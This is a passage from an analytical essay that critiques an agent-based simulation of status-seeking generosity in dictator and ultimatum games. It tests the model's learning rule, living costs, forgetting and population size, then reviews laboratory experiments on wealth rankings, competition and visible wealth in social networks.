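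As w grows without limit, the agent's own wealth stops mattering and the minimum approaches 1 − c. With no living costs, equal partners would then have to give each other everything, but they would gain nothing by playing because both would get richer at the same rate. Equal partners benefit from the relationship only because they also care about their own wealth.

### Leaving a stingy partner costs the leaver status

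So far the account has taken the rule for cutting ties as given. That rule sometimes makes agents act against their preference for being ahead, even though it looks like a direct consequence of that preference, since the tally comes from the same formula as the agent's status.

If both agents in an isolated pair without living costs give 40%, each gains 1 per round, so the status of each rises by 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. But the entry in each tally is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so they drop each other. Both would have done better to stay, because after they separate neither gains any wealth and their status stops rising.

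The tally is misleading because it leaves out what the agent itself earns as dictator in its game with that partner. That money counts as the agent's own achievement, although it disappears with the tie. Including it, a round with j changes i's status by

2(1 − x_i + x_j) − (1 − x_j + x_i) = 1 + 3x_j − 3x_i

Any agent that gives less than a third is therefore better off staying with a partner who gives nothing than leaving. If both give nothing, each gains one unit of status per round, and neither has a reason to leave or to become more generous. If agents left only when leaving raised their status, two partners could give nothing and stay together.

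Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is different because it avoids a loss of status. In the status model, each partner brings the agent a new sum of money to divide, and this money usually outweighs the partner's lead.

One could defend the rule as a form of commitment, since an agent known to leave stingy partners may receive larger gifts, even if leaving hurts it each time. Snellman and colleagues describe cutting ties as punishment for selfish behaviour. This is a reasonable way to think about resentment in people, but it adds an assumption to the better-than hypothesis, because the agents need both a wish to be ahead and a disposition to end relationships that still benefit them.

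### The learning rule and the drift towards extreme gifts

The agents keep changing their shares in the same direction until their status falls, without calculating any of these minimums. Snellman and colleagues call this hill climbing, after a standard method of finding a maximum by taking small steps uphill.

Hill climbing works if an agent compares its gain in each round with its gain in the previous one. In the status model, an agent instead compares its accumulated status before and after the round. It may gain 5 units in one round and only 3 in the next because it has become more generous, but its status has still risen, so it becomes more generous again.

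In an isolated pair that gives equal shares and has no living costs, both agents' status rises by 1 per round whether they give nothing, half or everything, so they have no reason to reverse. In a closed group with equal shares, status rises by k − c per round, so members also have no reason to reverse if they have more partners than they need to cover their living costs.

Even when shares are unequal, the last formula implies that an agent in a pair reverses only when its gift exceeds its partner's by more than a third of the sum. The difference is never that large in a pair where both tallies can stay positive, so neither agent reverses while the relationship is secure. If either agent is reducing its share, it eventually gives too little and loses its partner. The pairs that last are those in which both agents happened to be increasing their shares, and both keep increasing them until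 they give everything.

The simulation produced something close to this. With no living costs and no forgetting, the agents formed pairs and short chains. Chains had at most four members in a population of 100, but some had nine in a population of 300. Every linked agent gave away the full sum.

Snellman and colleagues suggest that the agents gave so much because, without living costs, they had no reason to tolerate unfairness. That explains why no pair gives less than half. But a pair that gives exactly half satisfies both tallies, and so does a chain of three in which the middle agent gives 5/7 and the other two give 3/7. Agents who foresaw when their partners would leave could have stopped at these values. In the pairs, at least, the giving beyond half therefore seems to come from the learning rule.

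Agents whose status keeps falling reverse direction every round, so they alternate between two neighbouring shares and never test whether a much smaller gift would help. An unsuccessful share can persist because the agent cannot move away from it.

The table compares two kinds of agent in isolated pairs, again without living costs or forgetting. The calculating agents know when a partner will leave and give as little as they safely can. The others follow the published learning rule.

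| What the agents want | Can they leave? | Share given by calculating agents | Share given under the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and a lead | Yes, when the tally is negative | Half | Everything, in the pairs that last |
| Wealth and a lead | No | Nothing | Anything from nothing to everything, depending on how they start |
| Wealth only | Yes, but they never do | Nothing | Nothing or everything, depending on their first direction |
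| Wealth only | No | Nothing | Nothing or everything, depending on their first direction |

Calculating agents give only when there is both a concern for relative wealth and the freedom to leave. The last column is much less favourable to the hypothesis. Money-only agents with fixed partners never lose wealth when there are no living costs, so they never reverse direction. If half of them start by increasing their shares, the average gift settles at 50%, well above what human dictators give. A substantial average gift therefore does not show that the agents' wish to be ahead contributed to it.

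Another weakness of the averages is that they include the shares of agents who had no one to give to. Snellman and colleagues define the prevalence of hypergenerosity as the proportion of all agents, with or without partners, whose share is above one half. With no living costs and no forgetting, this proportion was about 42% and the average share was just under 0.5. Since every agent with a partner gave everything, at least 58% of the agents must have had no partners.

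Even an isolated agent's share continues to change. Without living costs, its status stays the same, and the learning rule treats unchanged status the same as a rise, so its share drifts to one end of the range while it gives nothing to anybody. Isolated agents are probably rarer with a living cost of 7.5 and a forgetting rate of 2, where the average agent has well over eight partners, but the paper does not report how many there are.

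### How much other learning rules change the outcome

Economists have studied a similar rule in markets, which Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) call "win-continue lose-reverse" in *From Imitation to Collusion*. A firm that has changed its output continues in the same direction if its earnings increased and otherwise turns back. Steffen Huck and two co-authors had shown earlier that firms using this rule reach the output that maximises their joint profit if they all adjust at the same time. If firms with the same goal take turns instead, they end up at the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can earn more by changing its output alone.

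Friedman and colleagues had people play such a market game for 1,200 four-second periods. In markets with two firms, each would earn 10 under perfect competition, 40 at the Nash equilibrium and 69 with full collusion. Participants first competed almost as hard as they could, but after about 100 periods they began to cut their output, and pairs eventually came close to full collusion. Statistical models of their choices suggest that they combined matching each other's output with the win-continue lose-reverse rule. They never learned which output was best for them given what the others produced.

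This gives Snellman and colleagues some support, because it suggests that people use crude rules of this kind and that such rules can lead selfish players to cooperate. However, players in the market game respond to changes in earnings per period. If two partners in the dictator game reduced their shares together, their earnings would stay the same, so under win-continue lose-reverse both would turn back and the drift to the extremes would disappear.

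Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, describe a more careful learner. It tries a small random change, observes the effect on its payoff, and then moves in the better direction by an amount that depends on the size of the effect. They prove that players who learn this way reach a Nash equilibrium in large classes of games, even if they know nothing about the other players. With fixed partners, a status seeker who learned this way would find, on average, that smaller gifts raise its payoff, and would end up giving nothing.

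If partners can leave for good, a better learner may do worse. It would reduce the share it gives to below one half because each earlier reduction had benefited it, and would discover the minimum it must give only after losing its partner. In the simulation without living costs or forgetting, the surviving pairs stay together partly because their members have not learned that giving less would benefit them.

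In the ultimatum game, too, the way agents learn affects how fair they become. Most models assume that players imitate others who earn more. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), agents become fairer with Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the reward for each action from its own experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

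### The follow-up and a similar model

No one seems to have independently replicated the status model. The closest attempt is the follow-up paper by Snellman and colleagues, which includes a version with only the dictator game and no forgetting. In that version, short chains again lengthen and join into a complex network as living costs rise. The change happens at a living cost of about 2, about the same point as in the original simulation without forgetting.

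The follow-up also shows that playing in a fixed or a random order makes little difference, which rules out one possible artefact. It doesn't settle what causes the giving, because it uses essentially the same learning rule and reports the structure of the network instead of the average gift.

*Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, a 2023 review of networks whose links change in response to their members, supports the idea that the freedom to leave can matter. It concludes that this flexibility generally helps costly cooperation. In most of the games it covers, a link is valuable on average, so agents who cut links to uncooperative partners deprive them of income. The same is true in the status model. But in many of those games cooperation also creates wealth, while a gift in the dictator game only transfers it.

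*How strategy environment and wealth shape altruistic behaviour* (Pathak, Verma and colleagues, 2020) is the closest comparison. It simulates 50 agents who also respond to their wealth relative to their neighbours. In each round, an agent decides whether to pay 50 units per neighbour, and each neighbour receives double that amount. Poorer agents tend to do what most of their neighbours do. Richer agents are less inclined to cooperate among cooperators, but more inclined to do so among selfish neighbours, who might otherwise break their links with them. After each round, some pairs of agents can make or break links, and links to cooperators are more likely to last.

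About 59% of the agents end up cooperating. When Pathak and colleagues replace this decision rule with imitation of neighbours who earn more, cooperation quickly falls to almost zero. Changing how many pairs can revise their links has little effect, so in this model the decision rule matters far more than the rate at which agents can change partners.

The probabilities in the decision rule make the result less surprising. An agent exactly as rich as its neighbours cooperates with probability 0.6 if most of them cooperate and 0.4 if most do not. The final cooperation level of 59% is very close to 0.6, and Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters behind these probabilities control the outcome. The model shows that a rule that responds to relative wealth can sustain cooperation, but much of that cooperation comes directly from the rule.

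### Simulations that would separate the causes

Snellman and colleagues varied the living cost, the forgetting rate and the population size. Finding out what produces the giving would require changing the model's rules one at a time. The equations already suggest what should happen to isolated pairs without living costs or forgetting.

| Change to the model | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Agents adjust their shares to their own wealth alone but keep the original tally | No change: lasting pairs still give everything |
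| Agents keep the original learning rule but count only gifts in the tally | Nobody leaves, and pairs that give nothing survive alongside generous ones |
| Agents leave only if leaving would raise their status | Pairs that give nothing survive |
| Agents foresee when a partner will leave | Lasting pairs give half |
| Agents test small changes before adopting them, without foresight | Most pairs reduce their gifts and break up |
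| All shares start at zero | Pairs break up after the first round and never re-form |

The first two changes would be the most informative in the full network because they separate the giver's wish to be ahead from the recipient's. The original model always combines the two. If giving hardly changed when givers cared only about money, but collapsed when recipients stopped comparing themselves with their partners, the status model would mainly be about resentment of other people's success.

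In the status model, agents start with random shares, so many are generous before they have learned anything. Starting them all at zero would test whether giving can arise among agents who do not give at all, as it can in the partner-choice model of Debove and colleagues. With living costs and forgetting, broken ties can re-form, and some populations might begin to give even from zero, but the equations for pairs are not enough to determine whether they would.

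The results of each simulation should also include the average gift along a tie, separately from the average share across all agents, because the two can differ. In the patron-client example, the average share is 24.5%, but the average gift is 32.5% because every tie joins a patron to a client.

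## When the giving lasts in the status model: living costs, forgetting, population size and the right to refuse

In the simulations by Snellman and colleagues, ties and generosity depend on different conditions. Agents can form dense networks in which almost nobody gives anything, or have very few partners and give them everything.

| Living cost | Forgetting rate | Ties | Average share | Agents giving more than half |
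|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Pairs and short chains | Just under 0.5 | About 42% |
| High | 0 | Dense clusters and a looser network | Usually 0 among linked agents | About 5% at most |
| 7.5 | 2 | Trade associations, patrons and clients | About 0.25 | About 12% |
| 0 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Mostly complex networks | About 0.25 to 0.35 | 20% to 35% |

Except where the table mentions linked agents, the figures include agents without partners.

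### Living costs preserve ties without gifts

If agents never forget, a higher living cost makes them less generous. Linked agents give away the whole sum when the cost is zero, less as it rises, and usually nothing when it is high. The proportion of hypergenerous agents drops quickly from 42% to almost zero. Over the same range, agents gain more partners and the short chains join into a larger network.

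Snellman and colleagues attribute this to the tally. Agents drop neighbours who are getting richer, and a living cost slows everyone's enrichment, so it improves a neighbour's tally even if the neighbour gives nothing. When M = 1 and nobody forgets, the condition for closed groups in the previous section puts the smallest share that keeps a group together at half of each member's profit per round. If everyone has four partners and the living cost is 3, each member makes a profit of 1 and has to give half of the sum. At a living cost of 4, nobody makes a profit, so nobody has to give. When partners give equal shares, the ties that survive without gifts are therefore the ones that don't make anyone richer.

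Neighbours are especially unlikely to drop a penniless agent as a partner. Wealth cannot fall below zero, so an agent that has nothing and earns less than its living cost still has nothing after the round, and its neighbours record no gain against it. They keep it even if it gives nothing, provided that they tolerate a tally of exactly zero, as agents do in the original paper.

This explains why agents can stop giving, but not why they do. The learning rule offers a likely reason. Suppose an agent has k partners in a closed group where everyone else gives the same share, and it gives d more than they do. If all of them have savings, its status changes over the round by

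(k − c) − k(k + 2)d

The agent reverses a change in its giving only if the change lowers its status. With six partners and no living cost, it can give up to 12.5 percentage points more than the others before its status falls. At a living cost of 5 the margin is about 2 points, and at 6 it disappears. An agent that gives less than the others gains status in all three cases, so it keeps cutting the share it gives. Living costs therefore restrain the drift towards extreme generosity but not the drift towards giving nothing.

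Snellman and colleagues suggest that all the agents link up at the start, then cut ties until each has few enough partners for the living cost to protect the remaining ties. The printed equations do not support this. With 100 agents all linked to one another, an average share of one half and a living cost of 5, even an agent that gave everything away would receive about 49.5 from the others, and each of them would record −42.5 against it. Every tie would break in one round, and agents who never forget would never restore them. Since ties did survive in the simulations, the program presumably formed them more gradually than the printed rules imply.

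### Forgetting preserves ties and raises the average share

Once agents forget, the living cost has little effect on how much they give. The average share given stays around 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on the forgetting rate. Faster forgetting generally raises this share, steeply at first and then more slowly. But when the living cost is zero, the average first falls from almost 0.5 to about 0.25 as forgetting gets faster, then levels off before starting to rise.

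Faster forgetting also produces too many hypergenerous agents. At forgetting rates of 5 and above, between 20% and 35% of agents give more than half, whatever the living cost, compared with 12% of human dictators. The match with Engel's figures is therefore harder to improve than Snellman and colleagues imply. At their chosen living cost of 7.5, the average share given reaches the human figure of 28% only at a forgetting rate of about 4, but hypergenerosity is already above 12% at a rate of 2.5. A living cost of 5 looks more promising because the average reaches 28% at a rate of about 2, but hypergenerosity still exceeds 12% by a rate of 2.5.

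Forgetting raises the average share, which is odd because it also lets agents keep their partners while giving less. One clue is that without living costs, the average number of partners follows the forgetting rate almost exactly, which Snellman and colleagues call remarkable but do not explain. The conditions for ties to survive give the same number. When everyone gives nothing, an agent with k partners gains k − c per round, where c is the living cost. Its partners can forget up to γ0 of that gain, so they tolerate the agent as long as k is at most c + γ0, both in closed groups and in the loose network. When the living cost is zero, this limit equals the forgetting rate, γ0.

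The average agent thus has about as many partners as it could keep without giving them anything. This average includes isolated agents, so some ties may still depend on gifts. But it suggests that forgetting maintains much of the network and that something else causes the agents' generosity.

The learning rule is again one possible source. Forgetting lets groups stay together while their members make a profit, and a profit raises everyone's status. An agent that gives somewhat more than its partners may therefore still gain status and keep becoming more generous. This is at best part of the explanation. The margin in the formula above shrinks as groups grow, so if this were the whole explanation, generosity should fall markedly as living costs rise and agents acquire more partners, but it hardly does.

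The average share can also stay stable without stable relationships. In a sample run with a forgetting rate of 5 and no living cost, the network's properties fluctuated strongly throughout. At high forgetting rates, the whole network sometimes disappeared for a while. Agents kept their shares during these periods, although they had nobody to share with.

### Larger populations give less

Snellman and colleagues also ran the model with 50 to 400 agents instead of 100, keeping their chosen living cost and forgetting rate. The average share rises very slightly until the population reaches about 150, then declines slowly to just under 0.2 at 400. Hypergenerosity changes more, peaking at about 20% in populations of 150 and dropping to below 10% at 400.

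They find it encouraging that both figures stay fairly close to the human ones. The average stays close, but adding 50 agents raises hypergenerosity from about 12% to about 20%, so the close match at 100 agents depends partly on the choice of population size. To match the human figures as closely with 150 agents, they would probably have had to choose different values for the living cost and the forgetting rate.

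The average number of partners barely changes as the population grows. This is expected, because agents compare themselves only with their neighbours, and the limit of c + γ0 does not include the population size. The arrangement of the ties does change. In populations of up to 150, nearly all agents belong to one connected network. At 400, the largest network has only about 250 members, and many small groups have split off. The loose network of patrons and clients also grows relative to the trade associations.

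That growth may be why the average share falls, since clients give little. If patrons give 50% and clients 15%, as in the earlier example, the average drops from 25% to 20% when the proportion of patrons falls from two in seven to one in seven. In the sample run with 400 agents, many agents had only one partner. An agent can earn at most 2 per round from one partner, well below the living cost of 7.5, so these agents must have been out of money or living on savings. This fits the finding that ties can continue after they stop being profitable.

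Snellman and colleagues ran this version with at most 400 agents and say they cannot tell how very large populations would behave. The decline in giving might level off, but if it continued, the model would predict very little generosity in a large society.

### Which agents end up unequal

How unequal status-seeking agents become depends mainly on the living cost. Snellman and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient generally rises with the living cost and falls with the forgetting rate, but at living costs of 0 and 2.5 it falls steeply as the forgetting rate increases and then slowly rises again.

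Their description of two sample runs appears to contradict this.

| | Living cost 5, no forgetting | No living cost, forgetting rate 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest agent | Stays at 0 | Close to the average |
| Average wealth | Levels off below 300 | Grows steadily to tens of thousands |
| Richest agent | About four times the average | Close to the average |
| Gini coefficient according to the text | Tends to 0 | Just over 0.6 |

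The two Gini values must be the wrong way round. A coefficient near 0 is impossible when the poorest agent has nothing and the richest has four times the average, and one above 0.6 is impossible when everyone has nearly the same wealth. Snellman and colleagues made the same statement in both their preprint and the accepted manuscript. Swapping the values makes the two runs fit the general trend. A coefficient just over 0.6 would mean that wealth in the run with living costs was highly concentrated, because the highest possible value is 0.75 when nobody has more than four times the average.

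Living costs increase inequality because every agent pays the same amount. If one agent has six partners and another has ten, and all the partners give equal shares, the two agents earn 6 and 10 per round. After a living cost of 5 they keep 1 and 5, so the better-connected agent accumulates wealth five times as fast as the other. At this cost, agents with five partners or fewer never accumulate anything.

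Generosity contributes much less to the near-equality in the run without living costs, because equal gifts cancel out. The near-equality is therefore not evidence that the agents shared their wealth fairly.

### What the right to refuse changes

In the follow-up paper, Snellman and colleagues gave recipients some power to refuse. Each time an agent makes an offer, the pair plays the dictator game with probability d and the ultimatum game otherwise. Each agent has one offer for both games and a minimum it will accept in the ultimatum game. Agents never forget, and they adjust both numbers by trial and error, picking a new direction at random when their status falls.

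Snellman and colleagues place the change from short chains to a complex network roughly where the average number of partners passes two. This happens at a living cost of about 0.6 when agents play only the ultimatum game and about 2 when they play only the dictator game, where the change is more gradual. Mixtures of the two games fall in between.

| Living cost | Proportion of dictator games at which complex networks form |
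|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 63% |
| 1.50 | 85% |
| 1.75 | 99% |

The agents form complex networks below these proportions and mostly chains above them. At a living cost of 1, for example, a population that plays the dictator game 30% of the time forms a complex network, but one that plays it half the time does not.

Snellman and colleagues attribute the change to how many partners an agent needs to cover its living cost. An agent earns about 1 per round from each partner with a similar share, so two partners are no longer enough once the living cost exceeds 2. If partners sometimes refuse its offers, it earns less from each and needs a third partner at a lower living cost. They conclude that reciprocity makes complex communities easier to form, and that a society based on the dictator game needs more than three times as much outside pressure to maintain one.

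The arithmetic is correct, but agents in the model don't seek partners because they need money. They link with anyone whose tally permits it, whatever their own wealth. Need also can't explain why faster forgetting produced complex networks in the original simulations even without living costs. Tolerance explains both results better. Living costs reduce an agent's gains, and forgetting erases some of the resentment those gains cause, so both allow the agent to keep more partners.

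Refusals could work the same way. A refused offer leaves both players without the money, so agents get richer more slowly and give their partners less reason to leave. If only 30% of offers went through, a tie would be worth about 0.3 per round instead of 1, and the change would come at a living cost of about 0.6 instead of 2. The living cost at the change should then rise in a straight line with the proportion of dictator games, and in the table it nearly does. Snellman and colleagues do not report how often agents refuse, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the ultimatum game helps networks to form partly by destroying money, and reciprocity is not the whole explanation.

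The follow-up doesn't show whether the right to refuse makes status seekers more generous, because it reports the structure of the network but not the offers. The simulation could have tested whether the agents' minimum acceptable offers settle at one third, as Snellman and colleagues predict, and whether refusals raise gifts in the dictator game, since each agent makes the same offer in both games. When agents play only the dictator game, the follow-up matches the original model without forgetting, in which high living costs usually reduced gifts to zero. Some of its complex networks may therefore consist of agents who give each other nothing.

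*Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how the freedom to refuse affects giving in a model without status seekers. It simulates 50 players who either split a sum equally or keep almost all of it, and who tend to imitate players with higher payoffs. Each player has a good or bad reputation. A social norm determines how a dictator's latest division changes the dictator's reputation, given both players' reputations, and there are 256 possible norms of this kind.

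When everyone has to play, fewer than 34% of divisions are equal, whatever the norm. Zhang and colleagues then let recipients walk away half of the time from dictators with a bad reputation, which left both with nothing. Under 16 of the norms, more than 55% of divisions became equal. Letting dictators with a good reputation avoid recipients with a bad one had a similar effect, but under only ten norms. About half of the divisions would be equal if strategies drifted at random, so 55% is not high in itself, but it is well above the share that selection produces when nobody can leave. Under the other 240 norms, letting recipients walk away did not raise the share of equal divisions above 55%, so the effect depends heavily on which conduct earns a dictator a bad reputation.

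## What people do when they are ranked by wealth or by generosity

In the reputation model of Zhang and colleagues, dictators gain or lose standing by how they divide money, regardless of how much they own. People can compete for this kind of standing too, and the biologist Gilbert Roberts named this competitive altruism in 1998. If people choose their partners and prefer generous ones, anyone who wants to be chosen has to give more than the other candidates. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested the idea in 2007 and found that people gave more when an observer could later pick one of them as a partner, and that observers tended to pick whoever had given more.

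Wanting to come first can make people give more or less, depending on what the ranking measures. Suppose five people each divide $10 with a stranger, and four of them give nothing, nothing, $2 and $5. To come first in generosity, the fifth has to give more than $5. To come first in money kept, the fifth has to give nothing, and will tie with the two others who gave nothing. The better-than hypothesis covers both kinds of ranking, but the status model covers only wealth, so evidence that people compete to be generous doesn't support the status model.

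### Ranking dictators in the laboratory

*Does competition affect giving?* (Duffy and Kornienko, 2010) compared the two rankings using 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students sat in rooms of five, and in each of ten rounds every student divided $10 with the same anonymous person in another room. After each round, the experimenter wrote the five dictators' code letters on a blackboard in order. In some rooms the dictator who had kept the most came first, and in others the one who had given the most. In the remaining rooms the order was random, and the students knew this.

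The list showed no amounts, nobody could match the letters to faces, and a high rank earned no money. At the end, a randomly drawn round determined what the students took home from their own divisions.

| | Ranked by money kept | Random ranks | Ranked by money given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift, all rounds | $0.74 | $1.37 | $2.59 |
| Average gift, first round | $1.77 | $1.25 | $3.00 |
| Average gift, rounds 2 to 10 | $0.62 | $1.38 | $2.54 |
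| Gifts of nothing | 64% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Gifts of about half | 8.5% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| Gifts of more than half | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

Under the first ranking, students gave an average of 7.4% of the sum, the lowest average that Duffy and Kornienko knew of in any dictator game without a taking option. About the same share of students gave nothing as under random ranks, but the other gifts were smaller, averaging about $2.06 instead of $3.75. Compared with random ranks, ranking by money given made gifts much more common but only slightly larger, at about $4.08 on average. It was also the only version in which anyone gave more than half. Competition to look generous may therefore be a source of hypergenerosity, though hypergenerosity also occurs in ordinary dictator experiments without any ranking.

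Giving declined over time under both informative rankings and stayed about level under random ranks. The decline is easy to understand where students competed to keep money. Where they competed to give it, Duffy and Kornienko suggest that some students learned from their rank that they were giving more than they needed to, and others found the contest too expensive. A dictator can guarantee first place in giving only by handing over all $10, while guaranteeing first place in keeping costs nothing. A few students swung between giving nothing and giving more than half, perhaps because they were unsure which end of the list was better. In an earlier version of the experiment, a "#1" button for the top-ranked player raised giving further.

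Students in the same room reacted to each other's ranks, so the independent observations are the four rooms under each ranking rather than the individual students. On that basis, ranking students by the money they kept significantly reduced giving compared with ranking them by generosity or at random. There is only marginal evidence that ranking by generosity increased giving relative to random ranks (p = 0.10).

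Students may also have been trying to do what they thought the experimenter wanted. Duffy and Kornienko reply that, if so, first-round gifts should have been smallest when students were ranked by money kept, but they were smallest when ranks were random. Gifts should also have kept rising, or at least stayed high, when students were ranked by generosity.

The first part of this reply counts equally against their own explanation. The students knew from the start how the experimenter would rank them, so a wish to come first would produce the same order in the first round as a wish to please. With 20 students under each ranking, the unexpected order could be due to chance. The later rounds are more informative, because the fall from $1.77 to $0.62 once students began to see who had kept the most looks like a response to rank. But the ranking by generosity had its largest advantage over random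 ranks, $1.75, before anyone had seen a list. The gap then narrowed to $1.16, which fits a wish to please about as well as a wish to come first.

Answers to a questionnaire after the game also give the competitive explanation some support. Students whose answers were rivalrous and unsympathetic gave less when ranked by money kept, and also when ranked at random. Those whose answers were both rivalrous and altruistic were more inclined to compete in giving when ranked by generosity. Answers about wanting to please others had little relation to how much students gave, but those questions were not a reliable measure of the motive by Duffy and Kornienko's own test.

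Another limitation matters more for the status model: the blackboard compared dictators with the other four dictators in the room, but their gifts went to someone outside it. If a person values their own wealth plus their leads over four others, each dollar given to an outsider lowers their utility by five dollars' worth. If the recipient were one of the four, it would fall by six. Giving therefore lowered utility slightly less than it does in the model, yet people who could see their rank in wealth still gave very little. This fits the claim that a wish to be richer discourages giving in the short run. Recipients could not leave, so the experiment could not show whether the threat of losing a partner reverses the effect.

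### Whether coming first makes people less generous

A wish to be ahead may also influence who becomes rich. In *Relative Earnings and Giving in a Real-Effort Experiment* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, 2008), 108 students in Melbourne worked in groups of four for 20 minutes, replacing letters with numbers. The most productive member of each group earned 60 Australian dollars, and the others earned $45, $30 and $15. The students could then give money to each other.

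Twenty-nine percent of those who came first gave something, compared with 57% of those who came second. In a second version, a coin toss could reduce a person's score by 30% before the ranking, and the figures were 23% and 77%. There were only 27 groups, and the difference is statistically significant in the second version but not in the first. Fear of losing first place can't explain why those who came first gave less often. If nobody else gave, the top earner could give $14 to the person in third or fourth place and still have $46, a dollar more than the runner-up. People who cared about the size of their lead had a reason to keep the money, but so did people who cared only about money.

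Erkal and colleagues ran two more versions to test whether the rank itself made people less generous. In one, everyone did the same amount of work and chance decided who earned what. In the other, students competed as before but learned only afterwards that they would be able to give. In both versions, those in first place were as likely to give as those in second. The most likely explanation is that selfish people expected others to be selfish too, so they did not count on receiving anything, worked harder, and were more likely to finish first.

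The experiment gives little sign that outranking others makes people stingy. Many of the first-placed students said they had wanted to earn as much as possible. It is easy to read too much into the behaviour of people at the top, because in a tournament a person who wants money behaves the same way as a person who wants to be ahead.

People who like to compete don't seem to be less generous in general either. In *Competitiveness and Social Preferences*, by Demiral, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2025), 398 participants played a dictator game and two other games that measured their concern for others. At least five days later, they did sums for money and chose how much of their pay should depend on winning a competition. The most selfish participants staked 56% of their pay on competition, and everyone else staked about 60%. Across the whole sample, the share staked rose by about two percentage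 points with each extra point on a five-level scale of concern for others. That relationship was barely significant, and it disappeared when Demiral and colleagues analysed the two versions of the experiment separately.

A confident person may enter a contest for the money alone, without wanting to be ahead of others. Still, the result makes it harder to treat rivalry and generosity as opposite ends of one scale. The experience of competing may affect generosity more than a taste for competition does. Demiral and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of 45 experimental designs by Christoph Huber and others, which found that competition slightly worsens moral behaviour overall. The effect tends to be stronger where people compare themselves with each other.

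People may also respond when their lead in income shrinks. Gagnon, Saulle and Zaunbrecher (2021), in *Decreasing Incomes Increase Selfishness*, paired nearly 300 participants for a series of short tasks. In each period, one member of the pair earned €18 in total and the other €15, and a third of each income went into a common pot of €11. Each then proposed how to divide the pot, and the experimenters carried out one of the two proposals. Versions of the experiment varied when the money was earned but kept the totals the same. In one version, the richer person's wage stayed level while the poorer person's rose.

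Participants who were otherwise inclined to share gave about 12% less when their income was falling. The effect was clearest when their income fell relative to the other person's, and it appeared among richer participants when someone was catching up with them. In the whole sample, which included many people who never shared anything, the effect was only marginally significant.

This is some of the best evidence for one part of the status model, in which agents resent a partner's gains. But the result also fits a model in which nobody enjoys being ahead. Gagnon and colleagues explain it with people who dislike inequality and also dislike doing worse over time than others do.

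### When neighbours can see each other's wealth

The status model depends on people comparing their wealth with that of several neighbours and being able to drop a neighbour they resent. These experiments lack both conditions. *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), by Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, comes closer to meeting them. It placed 1,462 people in 80 online networks of about 17 members, who each started with about five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, members decided whether to pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, the same payoffs that Pathak and colleagues later used in their simulation. After each round, 30% of all pairs had a chance to make or break a tie.

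In half of the conditions, people could see their neighbours' wealth as well as their own. This lowered the rate of cooperation by about 21 percentage points and left people with an average of about one fewer neighbour. It also reduced average wealth by about 490 units, almost as much as the average starting wealth of 500 units. Unequal starting wealth by itself had no significant effect on cooperation or on the number of neighbours.

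The fall in cooperation is a problem for the status view. If comparison with neighbours sustained giving whenever partners could leave, making the comparison easier should have increased giving. A possible defence is that the immediate incentives work strongly against cooperation. Someone with five neighbours who cares only about money loses 250 units by cooperating. By the status model's measure, the same person loses 2,000, because the 250 units count six times and the neighbours' combined gain of 500 is added. Ten rounds may be too few for the fear of losing partners to outweigh this loss. But in that case, generosity in the model depends on a long process of adjustment that people in these networks did not go through.

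When wealth was visible, how richer people behaved depended on how unequal everyone had been at the start. Where people had started out very unequal, those who were richer than their neighbours cooperated less than poorer people did, and the rich stayed rich. Where everyone had started with the same amount, those who had become richer cooperated more. A general wish to stay ahead would predict that richer people cooperate less in both cases. Their greater cooperation after an equal start looks more like a norm of fairness, or like successful cooperators continuing with what had worked for them.

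Nishi and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the loss of ties, which is that there were fewer cooperative people to connect with. Under the status model, some of the loss would come from resentment of neighbours' gains. Distinguishing the two explanations requires data on whom people drop.

*Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,080 people in 40 networks, in which everyone could see their partners' wealth. In each of 19 rounds, participants gave between 0 and 50 units to every partner, and in the basic version each partner received double the amount given. Every three rounds, participants could drop one partner and propose a tie with someone new.

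People mostly dropped partners who cooperated little. But among equally cooperative partners, Melamed and colleagues found that participants who dropped someone were more likely to drop a richer one. In the basic version, participants with richer partners also gave less. Both findings resemble the status model, in which a partner's growing wealth can cancel out the benefit of that partner's gifts.

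They chose new partners differently, preferring richer candidates even in the basic version, where a wealthy partner's contribution was worth no more than a poor one's. In another version, where contributions from wealthy people were worth more to recipients, this preference was about twice as strong, and people gave more to rich partners instead of less. An agent in the status model will accept a stranger of any wealth and has no reason to seek out a rich one. People seem to resent wealth in some existing partners but find it attractive in prospective ones, perhaps because they hope to benefit from it.

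People can cooperate a great deal when wealth is visible. In the last four rounds of the basic version, participants who had started out equal gave about 42 of a possible 50 units. This figure excludes people who had lost all their partners, who made up 15.5% of participants across the experiment. Everyone could see wealth, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given more without that information.

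The effect of visible wealth may depend on whether giving leaves the giver with less. In *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks* (2019), by Shirado, Iosifidis and colleagues, people in a fixed network received 30 units of spare Wi-Fi capacity in each of 15 rounds. They could not use it themselves but could divide it among their neighbours as they liked, and their earnings depended on what their neighbours sent them.

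A status seeker who expected nothing in return would waste all 30 units, since each unit given away makes a neighbour richer. But the participants gave more to neighbours who had been generous to them and less to those who had been stingy. Six hundred of them could also see how much each neighbour had accumulated, which barely changed how they reciprocated and had no measurable effect on inequality. The status model's tally combines how a neighbour has treated someone with how rich that neighbour is, but the participants seem to have responded to the treatment and largely ignored the wealth.

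### Choosing partners and treating them differently

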